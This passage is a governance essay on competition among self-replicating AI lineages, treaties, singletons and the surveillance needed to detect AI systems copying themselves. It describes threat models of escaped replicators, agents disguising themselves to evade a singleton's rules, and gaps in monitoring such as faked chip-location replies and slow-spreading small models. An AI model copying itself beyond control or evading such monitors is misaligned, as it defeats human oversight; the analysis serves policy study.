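*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi's paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future is not necessarily bad. Competition also does not always lead to one, since people set up some forms of it, such as markets and elections, for a purpose.

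Assadi's main historical example is agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it.

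Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could forbid practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Such a government might form if societies keep becoming larger and more complex, as they have over history, or if one country's economy suddenly grows much faster than the rest and it conquers them. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% during the industrial revolution. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did might later break up.

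Another approach is strong coordination among many independent parties. Assadi takes an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied the fishers of Alanya in Turkey. The fishers limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They enforced the system themselves, without an outside authority.

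States have a harder time reaching agreements because they hide information about their strength and determination and can't bind themselves to keep a promise. If one country makes a concession to a stronger rival, for example, the rival may use what it gained to demand more.

Technology might help with both problems. Cryptography could let states prove particular facts without revealing others, and rivals might jointly build "treaty bots", machines that automatically enforce an agreement. But each side would have to trust software that the other helped write. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote innocent-looking inspection software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a nuclear weapon, so a state could get credit for dismantling fakes.

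Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to solve this problem by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts it, because neural networks may understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains.

The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let people safely ignore their competitors. Before ocean navigation improved, the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them. Buterin's secure computers would have a similar effect. Assadi considers it unclear whether technology will favour defence in the long run. Even if it does, people might have to consume less now to benefit.

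If competition always wins when all three conditions are absent, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who gives each condition an even chance of holding if the earlier ones fail must put the probability at 12.5% or more. Getting it below 1% requires about 79% confidence in each condition. Assadi adds that the probability should be lower if humanity may die out or lose control to AI first.

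Competition may not always eliminate practices that make countries less competitive. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks they could compete better if they didn't. He argues that technology has recently changed too fast for selection to weed out such practices, and that selection may catch up if progress slows. Selection among AI lineages might not require a slowdown, because a lineage with generations of a few days can go through hundreds of them between one major technology and the next.

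### What would make coordination strong enough

An agreement on AI systems has to cover everyone who could host a fast-growing lineage, including states that only rent out servers. This may involve only a few dozen countries while replication requires large data centres, but it would involve nearly every country if small models can replicate on household devices.

An agreement also has to last. One with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has about even odds of surviving 34 years. After most treaties lapse, governments can negotiate a new one, but a new treaty won't recapture an unconstrained replicator that someone released during the lapse.

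The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how often members catch a cheat. In the payoff table, a penalty slightly above 2 is enough if they catch every cheat. If they catch only one in four, the penalty has to exceed 8, which is twice what each side gains from the agreement. A state is unlikely to accept such a penalty voluntarily. For environmental treaties, Jon Hovi and colleagues, whom Assadi cites, suggest that each country deposit a large sum in advance and lose it if it breaks the rules.

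Detection also has to be fast, because a population that doubles every three days can double about 120 times between yearly inspections. A fisher in Alanya could see at once if someone had taken his spot, and he had a reason to object. A state has less reason to impose sanctions, since it bears part of the burden itself and shares the benefit with everyone else.

### Three earlier agreements

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combines a reward with a threat. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries use civilian nuclear power and, as Assadi notes, withholds that help from countries it finds trying to build weapons. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, and only four more countries have nuclear weapons today. One of them, North Korea, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003.

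AI is harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons are, because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium from large, specialised plants, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has also survived several failures because its members can deter a new nuclear state, but they could not deter an escaped lineage of AI systems that kept growing and had no territory and nobody in charge.

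The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, comes closest to full coverage because every member of the United Nations takes part. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the agreement, and companies developed substitutes, so cheating brought little profit. Scientists can also detect violations in the air. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one banned chemical and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

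Atmospheric measurements can reveal emissions from a factory that breaks an agreement, but no comparable method would reveal an AI system copying itself on a private server. There is also no obvious substitute for a model that works faster because it skips its checks. A factory that breaks the rules does damage in proportion to its output, whereas a single self-copying AI system can multiply.

The norm against cloning people seems the most encouraging case, but it has never been tested by the kind of competition that AI creates, because a cloned child would give a country no military or economic advantage. Countries with very different governments have adopted similar rules, although no binding worldwide treaty requires them to. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human being, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

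### Steps taken in 2026

| Step | Whom it binds so far | To do what |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' open letter, July | Nobody | It asks the US government for support |
| Amodei's essay, September | Anthropic, by its own promise; OpenAI has promised the same | Let outside evaluators work inside the company |
| White House accord, September | Six companies, voluntarily | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |
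| US-China dialogue, September to November | Both governments, politically | Hold talks and create a channel for reporting serious incidents |
| British and American bills | Nobody unless they pass | They would ban superintelligence |

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on July 28. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, all employees of leading AI companies, as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories want the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a stop or even a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated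 research*.

Amodei went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, coordination on pace across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step a company can take alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company that dropped its controls would risk damaging its reputation and displeasing Trump. The accord changes the numbers in the payoff table only if those risks outweigh the advantage from defecting.

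The US and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent did not say in his November 10 remarks whether the channel was working.

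Trump and President Xi Jinping went slightly further when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when negotiations would start. Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement does not appear in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

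Three days before the meeting, the US tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Such limits can slow a rival's AI lineages without its consent, but they also give the rival a reason to make its own chips. Bessent thinks China is trying to do so but is many years behind.

The British and American bills would have the force of law. Alex Sobel, a British member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law without the government's support. The non-profit ControlAI drafted the bill, which would restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to superintelligence (Mondaq, 2026). It defines superintelligence by its power to get round or disable human authorities so as to seriously damage national security.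 A small model that spread aggressively enough might meet that definition.

In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the act would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning AI systems that require at least 10²⁵ training operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. It would then permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could disempower humanity. Some offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years.

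The pause would stop much deliberate variation among the largest models, but small replicators might fall below its training-compute threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size of Palisade's best open-weight replicator, would therefore reach the threshold only after training on about 62 trillion tokens. The new department's secretary could adjust the threshold each year.

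A country that banned superintelligence alone would also be keeping a limit that other countries do not. The sponsors of the US bill anticipated this, and their bill calls for international agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Both the House and Senate versions were still in committee in late 2026. Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’*. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that the Democrats won both chambers in November. But Trump opposes rules that would "stifle" superintelligence, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

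### When the leaders agree among themselves

The payoff table also describes a price-fixing cartel. Two companies that keep prices high get 8 each, one that undercuts the other gets 10, and a price war leaves both with 4. The companies gain at their customers' expense. A pact to slow AI development could make everyone safer, but it could also let the companies spend less on research and charge more for old models. Deposits, inspections and penalties would help enforce either kind of agreement.

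Leading companies would have reason to favor limits that newcomers can't afford to meet. If three of them agreed to release nothing new for a year and persuaded a government to license only companies with safety budgets as large as theirs, they would keep out careful rivals as well as careless ones. The surviving lineages of AI systems would be their own, whether or not those were the safest.

States face the same suspicion. Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. If both countries slowed down equally, the US would keep that lead, so China could see an equal limit as a way of holding it in second place. Countries without nuclear weapons have long made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

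A public body could reduce the risk that the agreement becomes a cartel by setting the limit itself, applying it to newcomers on the same terms, and forbidding members to discuss prices or divide up customers. It could also give the agreement an expiry date so that members would have to justify renewing it, though each renewal would give a nervous member an easy chance to leave.

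## A singleton as the remedy

A treaty lasts only while its members choose to keep it, and any state that leaves can let its AI lineages grow faster than everyone else's. A singleton, in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level, would remove that option. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), this agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

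### What would count as one

A democratic world republic and a world dictatorship would both be singletons. So would a superintelligent machine, if nobody else could threaten it or thwart its plans.

Bostrom uses the word "agency" so broadly that a singleton doesn't need a government. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, he would count those cultures and their values as one agency. He would also count a moral code that tells its followers to favour each other, provided it spreads to everyone and coordinates their actions. Such a code could enforce itself. If 600 out of 1,000 traders follow it and deal only with one another, an outsider has about 400 possible partners but would have about 600 after adopting the code.

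A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach. But the universe could contain many singletons, as long as they were too far apart to affect each other.

A singleton could also interfere with very little. Its inhabitants could pursue their own goals, as people do in a liberal democracy, and elect representatives to set its policies. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules so discreetly that people hardly notice. To control selection among AI systems, a singleton would need power over how lineages copy themselves and acquire resources, but not over what people read or whom they marry.

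### Bostrom's argument

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has so far.

1. Much of what makes life worthwhile, such as friendship, play and perhaps consciousness itself, may not help anyone multiply in future conditions.
2. Agents who spend resources on these things will then lose out to agents who spend everything on growth.
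3. Nobody can reliably prevent such pure growers from appearing, so people have to change which traits pay.
4. A state that does this alone will fall behind states that don't.
5. Only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, can therefore keep such a policy going indefinitely.

Bostrom calls the agents who value more than growth "eudaemonic", from a Greek word for flourishing. To show how they might lose, he imagines uploads, which are human minds running as software. They pay specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and finally their decision-making. Uploads who insist on thinking for themselves are less efficient, and competitors without that attachment displace them. The result could be a rich and intricate economy with nobody conscious in it. In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only dull work.

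Art and play might survive as extravagant displays, like a peacock's tail, which shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it. Bostrom doubts this because software doesn't need to attract a mate, and an auditor could verify an agent's qualities with fewer resources than the agent would need to display them.

Eudaemonic agents might lose without going extinct, keeping their numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. Bostrom considers this a disaster too, because the agents that outgrow them would use up resources that could have supported good lives.

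The third step is that locking goals in place would not be a reliable safeguard. Even exact copies would change as they learned, upgraded themselves or combined their abilities in new ways, and preventing all such change would require freezing society. Bostrom also assumes that some people alive today would gladly copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead, so the population would include people who favor growth from the start.

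Bostrom sees no strong reason either to expect evolution to take this course or to rule it out. He claims that if it does, only a singleton can stop it.

### Taxing growth

Bostrom prefers to tax the practices that give pure growers their advantage and to subsidise eudaemonic agents. Banning those practices would be the simplest policy, but many of them are also useful. The policy only has to restrain agents without an inner life that would take over the resources eudaemonic agents live on. He wouldn't penalise the rest, since property-owning robots could make everyone richer.

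Suppose every agent earns 10% a year on its wealth. Pure growers reinvest all their earnings. Eudaemonic agents spend 40% of their earnings on other things, so their wealth grows by only 6% a year. If the growers start with 1% of all wealth, they own half after about 124 years. A tax on the growers' income, paid out to the eudaemonic agents, can keep each group's share of wealth constant.

| Growers' share of wealth | Tax on growers' income that keeps it there | Growth of both groups |
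|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.6% | 6.04% |
| 50% | 20% | 8% |
| 90% | 4% | 9.6% |

The necessary tax rate falls as the growers get richer, because each percentage point raises more money for fewer recipients. But the tax also becomes harder to collect. Growers who own nine-tenths of all wealth could probably buy the legislature or raise an army, and Bostrom expects powerful growers to try both to rob others and to secure favourable laws. The singleton therefore has to take control while the growers are still weak, even though the tax looks most burdensome then.

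Damage could also begin long before the growers dominate, because eudaemonic states that expect to lose may give up their way of life in order to compete.

Bostrom considers whether people could pay to preserve what they value, without any tax. He gives three reasons for doubt: growers might steal from them, their descendants might stop caring, and each person would be tempted to leave the expense to others.

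A single country could impose the tax, but in the example its economy would then grow by about 6% a year, while a neighbour of pure growers would grow by 10%. If the neighbour started with 5% of their combined wealth, it would have half after about 80 years. Selection among countries would therefore still favour pure growers, even though the tax had stopped selection among the country's own inhabitants.

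Bostrom also considers what would happen if everyone fought over resources instead. Eudaemonic agents wouldn't necessarily lose, because alliances would include both kinds of agent. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to their allies, those who chose the winning side would be safe afterwards. But the winning alliance would then be a singleton, so he would rather create one without the war.

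### Weak points in the argument

Some valuable traits may carry no competitive disadvantage, in which case selection wouldn't remove them. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, suggests that any mind able to model itself and the world might be conscious, so that even agents that ruthlessly pursue growth would have experiences. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to settle this. Carlsmith is less hopeful that pleasure, or kindness to those too weak to return it, would survive selection.

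Eudaemonic agents might also avoid losing by delaying consumption until the contest is over, as Christiano proposed for aligned AI. Carlsmith thinks this could fail against "locusts", agents that want growth for its own sake. Most competitors have a reason to agree to slow down. Even an agent that wants to turn galaxies into paperclips loses if everyone burns up galaxies in a race to reach the next one. Locusts lack that reason because they want to burn resources to expand. On this view, ordinary agreements could handle most competitors, and force would be needed only to prevent locusts from arising or becoming strong.

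Growth also can't continue forever. Bostrom notes that even settlers expanding at the speed of light would gain resources far more slowly than software can multiply. Whether this limit protects eudaemonic agents depends on property rights. If growth in the example stopped after 80 years and courts protected everyone's holdings, the growers would end up with about 16% of all wealth, and the tax could be unnecessary. Without police and courts to protect those holdings, growers could then expand only by taking from others, so the end of growth would make the conflict worse.

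A state that taxes growth among its own members might survive among rivals if it had a large lead and could defend itself with few resources. In a discussion below Carlsmith's talk, one reader put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people make such claims. Even a perfect defence would protect only what the state already owned, and its faster rivals would still claim most of the unowned stars.

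Assadi treats strong coordination as an alternative to world government, which suggests that a singleton isn't the only remedy. The disagreement is partly about words, since Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes a stable alliance of leading powers. He would call an alliance a singleton if its members couldn't leave and it could suppress every challenge. An alliance that members can leave has the weaknesses of a treaty. His claim that only a singleton would work is therefore easier to accept than it first sounds, but it is also a weaker argument for a world state, because it supports only the need for a rule that holds everywhere and that nobody can escape.

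### Selection moves inside

A singleton would end selection among rival states, but the agents living under it would still copy themselves, vary and compete. Bostrom expects it to steer this competition, perhaps by setting separate tax codes for eudaemonic agents and growers and banning the most dangerous types of agent. It would also have to stop any agent from becoming strong enough to overthrow it.

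A singleton's rules would themselves favour AI systems that evade them. In *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that when human foragers enforced norms against destructive competition, evolution similarly favoured people who appeared to serve the group while conspiring with allies to get ahead.

A grower could avoid the tax in the example by passing itself off as eudaemonic. If the disguise cut its annual growth from 10% to 7%, it would still outgrow those who pay the tax or live as eudaemonic agents, who grow by about 6% a year. Disguised growers would rise from 1% of all wealth to half in about 490 years, compared with 124 years without a tax. The singleton would therefore have centuries to find a better test, but it would have far less time if AI lineages went through a generation in days rather than years.

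### Copied minds that act as one

The officials who enforce the rules could change too. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a way to prevent this with emulations, software models that behave like particular human brains. A government would save the state of one loyal official, test it exhaustively and run as many copies as it needs. Each copy would work for a short time before the government deleted it and started another from the same saved state. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010) extends the argument to intelligent software in general.

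Suppose an official has a 0.1% chance each day of becoming disloyal. After ten years without a reset, about 97% of officials would be disloyal. With weekly resets, the share would never exceed 0.7%. A disloyal copy would also have no descendants unless it left instructions for the next one.

Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. He expects competition to favour such groups even if no government sets out to create them. An employer could save a worker's state at peak concentration and start a new copy from it for every short task. It could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Workers who objected to deletion would be less productive. Once emulations had multiplied until wages barely covered their hardware, even a modest disadvantage would leave these workers unable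 to pay for theirs.

War would favour superorganisms as well. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that would destroy the enemy but kill 90% of the attacker's own population. Ordinary people would see that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved files.

Copies of trusted officials might help rival states form a singleton peacefully. In Shulman's scheme, each state contributes copies of its own trusted official to a joint inspection team, which runs inside a sealed program whose code everyone can read. Any member can alert the world to a violation, but messages must be short and public so nobody can smuggle out secrets. After an inspection, the team returns to its saved state and forgets what it saw. States could therefore admit inspectors without exposing their defences, which would remove one of the main obstacles to a treaty. If enough states joined, the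 inspectors could become the enforcement arm of a singleton.

Competition might still decide whose values a singleton served. Shulman warns that selection could produce emulations with inhuman values before anyone stopped it. He suggests choosing and testing the earliest emulations for benevolence, so that any later superorganism would start from them.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Loyalty is usually stronger in a team than in a nation, and the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions. Copies that learn different jobs can't easily merge what they have learned into one mind, while a single all-purpose version may do each job worse than a specialist. He thinks property and contracts would achieve most of the coordination that shared values would. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation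 that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He expects copying to make organisations somewhat larger, but not to unite a whole civilisation.

These drawbacks are a good reason to doubt that superorganisms would conquer everyone else. They matter less once a singleton exists, because it has no rivals and can tolerate inefficient officials. But it can't ignore them altogether, because inspectors who forget everything each week will have trouble catching evaders who remember and learn.

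Resets also do nothing about selection among agencies. Suppose two agencies start with equal budgets, and the budget of the one that reports more threats grows by 5% a year relative to the other's. After 30 years it has 81% of their combined budget. Every official may still be an exact copy of a tested original, yet the government has become much more alarmist. To prevent this, someone has to monitor how the singleton chooses which officials to copy, which makes the monitor a very powerful official.

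### Settling other stars

Distance makes enforcement harder. If a colony 25 light-years away breaks the law, the central government learns of it 25 years later, and its response takes at least another 25 years to arrive. An AI population that doubled every year could double 50 times before the response arrived, though it would more likely use up everything within its reach first.

The race to settle space could also recreate the competition that a singleton was supposed to end. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other oases. If each colony launches *N* seeds, and it takes *A* launches on average for one seed to survive the journey, the number of new colonies per old one is

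*G* = *N* / *A*.

This formula ignores oases that others have already taken, but the omission hardly matters at the leading edge, where Hanson shows that *G* settles at 1. If each colony founded two others, some lineage could launch earlier with fewer seeds, still replace itself, and pull ahead. The frontier therefore goes to colonists who turn all their spare growth into speed rather than stopping to enjoy their star.

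Hanson assumes that colonists differ in their values or can change them, that colonies choose their own strategies, and that nobody enforces property rights over unclaimed oases. A singleton that could control its colonies would change these conditions, for instance by assigning stars in advance so that nobody gained by getting there first. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson expects growth to hit hard physical limits within a million years, with colonists still competing at the edge of the expansion.

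Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, one of which would require colonists to give all their offspring the same desire. As technology improved, the singleton would demand stricter checks, so that the chance of defection approached zero.

The chance that a new colony defects would have to approach zero quickly. If the number of colonies doubles each generation and one new colony in a million defects, the singleton should expect about one defector in the twentieth generation alone. For the expected number of defectors per generation to shrink while colonies keep doubling, the chance of defection has to fall by more than half each generation. Bostrom adds that a singleton could postpone settlement until it had the necessary technology.

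Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes that every probe sent to found a colony carry a superintelligent AI, which would remain the strongest power there. The AI would enforce a short universal code against seizing other people's resources, destroying the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale, and would otherwise let the colony govern itself. It would also stop any new probe from leaving without a nightwatchman of its own. This arrangement would fit Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton, even though most decisions would be made locally.

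If every nightwatchman had the same design, one flaw could endanger every colony. Forethought considers using many designs but notes that this makes it likelier that at least one is flawed. If each design had an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, using a single design would carry a 1% chance of exposing every colony. Using 100 designs would raise the chance of at least one flawed design to 63%, though most colonies would have sound nightwatchmen. Using many designs is therefore safer if a flaw harms only the colonies that have it, but riskier if a single rogue colony can ruin the rest. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

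A singleton could avoid these problems by forbidding interstellar settlement. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects a strong world government to be tempted by such a ban, because independent colonies could undo its controls on competition and population. The ban would have to be almost perfect, since one lineage that escaped and kept expanding could undo the effect of stopping all the others. It would also leave the civilisation at a great disadvantage if it met aliens who had expanded freely. Carlsmith guesses that life is too rare for any aliens to be within reach, though he admits he could be wrong.

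### Good, bad or neutral

Bostrom says a singleton could be "good, bad, or neutral". A good one could prevent arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space and harmful evolution. It could also stop one group from using a technological breakthrough to seize most of the world's resources. The definition concerns only who holds power, so it guarantees none of these benefits. An unconstrained replicator that eliminated all its rivals would also be a singleton if its copies acted as one. LessWrong's *Singleton* notes that a singleton might destroy the civilisation it came to rule.

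Bostrom's main worry is that, under a singleton, a single failure could ruin the whole civilisation. When one state today adopts a ruinous policy, others may overtake it, its people may leave, and better ideas can arrive from abroad. Suppose each of 20 independent states has a 5% chance of going badly wrong in a century. At least one of them probably will, but there is practically no chance that all 20 will. Under a singleton with the same risk, there would be a 5% chance of things going badly wrong for everyone, with nobody outside to help. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce this danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it.

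Trying to create a singleton could also start a war, especially if one country tried to impose it on others strong enough to resist. Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. But in his 2004 paper he treats which policies to support today as a separate question, because a singleton could prevent harmful evolution and still be a permanent worldwide tyranny.

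## The surveillance and centralisation that enforcement needs

Anyone who enforces limits on copying, whether a treaty organisation or a singleton, has to find out where AI systems are running. How far this intrudes on people's lives depends mostly on how much hardware a dangerous system needs. Inspectors can leave homes alone if such a system needs a building full of chips, but they have to check homes too if it can run on a television box.

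### From chip factories to household devices

The numbers in this table are rough, but the rows differ so much that precision hardly matters.

| What the enforcer watches | Number in the world | Means of checking | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories for advanced chips | A few dozen | A registry of chips and their buyers | Chips sold earlier, smuggled chips |
| Large data centres | About a thousand | Power use, inspections, reports from the chips | Smaller sites, and much of what the chips are doing |
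| Rented servers | Thousands of providers, millions of customers | Customer identification, usage records | Stolen accounts, small jobs |
| Private computers | One to two billion | Software that scans for models | Altered models, computers without the software |
| Phones and household devices | Tens of billions | Internet traffic, manufacturers' updates | Anything that spreads slowly |

Chip production is the easiest stage to monitor. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A registry could record each AI chip when it leaves the factory and whenever somebody sells it. Ordinary people would barely notice, since few own such chips. However, the registry wouldn't show what any chip was computing.

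A chip could also report roughly where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. An owner who managed to extract the secret key could fake the reply from another computer.

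Large data centres are hard to hide because 100,000 AI chips and their cooling use well over 100 megawatts, enough for a small city. Electricity records and satellite images can reveal the site, but only someone with access to the chips can tell what the chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check that snapshots from a random sample of chips matched those records. This could reveal a secret training run, but a replicator only has to run a finished model, which requires no training.

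Cloud providers can identify their customers, but they may have to examine what a program does to tell a replicator from an ordinary business program. Some sell confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data encrypted in memory while the server works on it, so the provider can't look. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this. An enforcer would have to restrict it or accept that some rented servers can't be inspected.

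Software would have to search people's files on their private computers. In 2021, Apple announced a much narrower search that would check photos for known images of child abuse as users uploaded them. Security researchers objected that governments could make Apple look for other things, and Apple dropped the plan the next year. A search for AI models would also work less well, because even slight retraining changes a model's fingerprint.

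Household devices are even harder to search, so an enforcer would have to rely mostly on their internet traffic. Internet providers can spot a device that suddenly contacts thousands of unfamiliar addresses. But a small model takes up several gigabytes, about as much as a film, so a television box that sent out one copy a week might go unnoticed.

### Why smaller models need more watching

Suppose an inspector visits a site with 100,000 chips and wants a 95% chance of finding at least one running a forbidden system. The smaller the system, the more chips the inspector has to check.

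| Chips running the forbidden system | Chips the inspector must check |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 100 | About 3,000 |
| 10 | About 26,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

Palisade's best open-weight replicator needed only one chip, so random checks would be nearly useless against it unless they covered almost every chip. Smaller models can also run in more places, so a limit on systems that need one chip would affect universities, small businesses and some hobbyists, as well as the data centres affected by a limit on systems that need 1,000 chips.

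False alarms become a problem when enforcement extends to private computers. Suppose software scans two billion computers, 100 of which are running a replicator. It catches 99 of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. The enforcer then has about two million alarms, of which only about one in 20,000 is real. If each takes an hour to investigate, a little over 1,000 full-time investigators could check them all in a year. That workload is manageable, but the investigators would have searched the computers of about two million people who had done nothing wrong.

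### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives the general argument for accepting this much surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where nobody can put a ball back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

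His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only a few people in every million wanted to destroy a city, civilisation couldn't survive that many bombs.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The condition has three features:

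- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably solve the most serious conflicts of interest among states.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom expects little from changing the third feature. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the risk from very easy weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many destroyers a new technology would require. If the number is equally likely to be around ten, 100, 1,000 and so on across five powers of ten, halving the supply of destroyers lowers that supply by 0.3 of one power, which is 6% of the range. He also rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic and ruinously expensive, though he supports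 slowing the most dangerous kinds and speeding up protective ones.

That leaves preventive policing, which would stop individuals before they act, and global governance, which would restrain states. AI replicators could require both, because one careless or malicious person could release one, and a state might gain by letting its companies ignore the limits. Bostrom's own AI example is a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose to a less careful rival.

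To show what thorough policing might look like, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, whose cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings for AI to interpret. If the AI finds something suspicious, a human "freedom officer" looks at the recording and may question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and hides faces unless an investigation needs them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, watching everyone would take less than 1% of world output, and savings on crime might cover the expense.

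The tags would be less useful against AI systems than against bomb-makers. They would record a person typing the command that releases a replicator, but not the agent then copying itself from one server to another, because that wouldn't appear on anyone's screen. So the enforcer would still have to monitor the machines.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is a fair objection to the example of easily made bombs, although Bostrom's argument needs only a few such people. It is weaker for replicators, because somebody could release one by accident or to make money.

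Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He doesn't conclude that the world should build the Panopticon. Strong surveillance could help despots prevent rebellions, and it could make people afraid to say anything unconventional. A world government would also carry the danger he saw in a singleton, that one failure could ruin everything. Better surveillance at home could make war between states more likely, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

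His strongest practical argument is that a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, whereas a surveillance system takes years to build. He therefore considers building one in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", but suggests that a carefully designed system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic, though this depends on its safeguards holding during the panic.

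### Why tyranny might last

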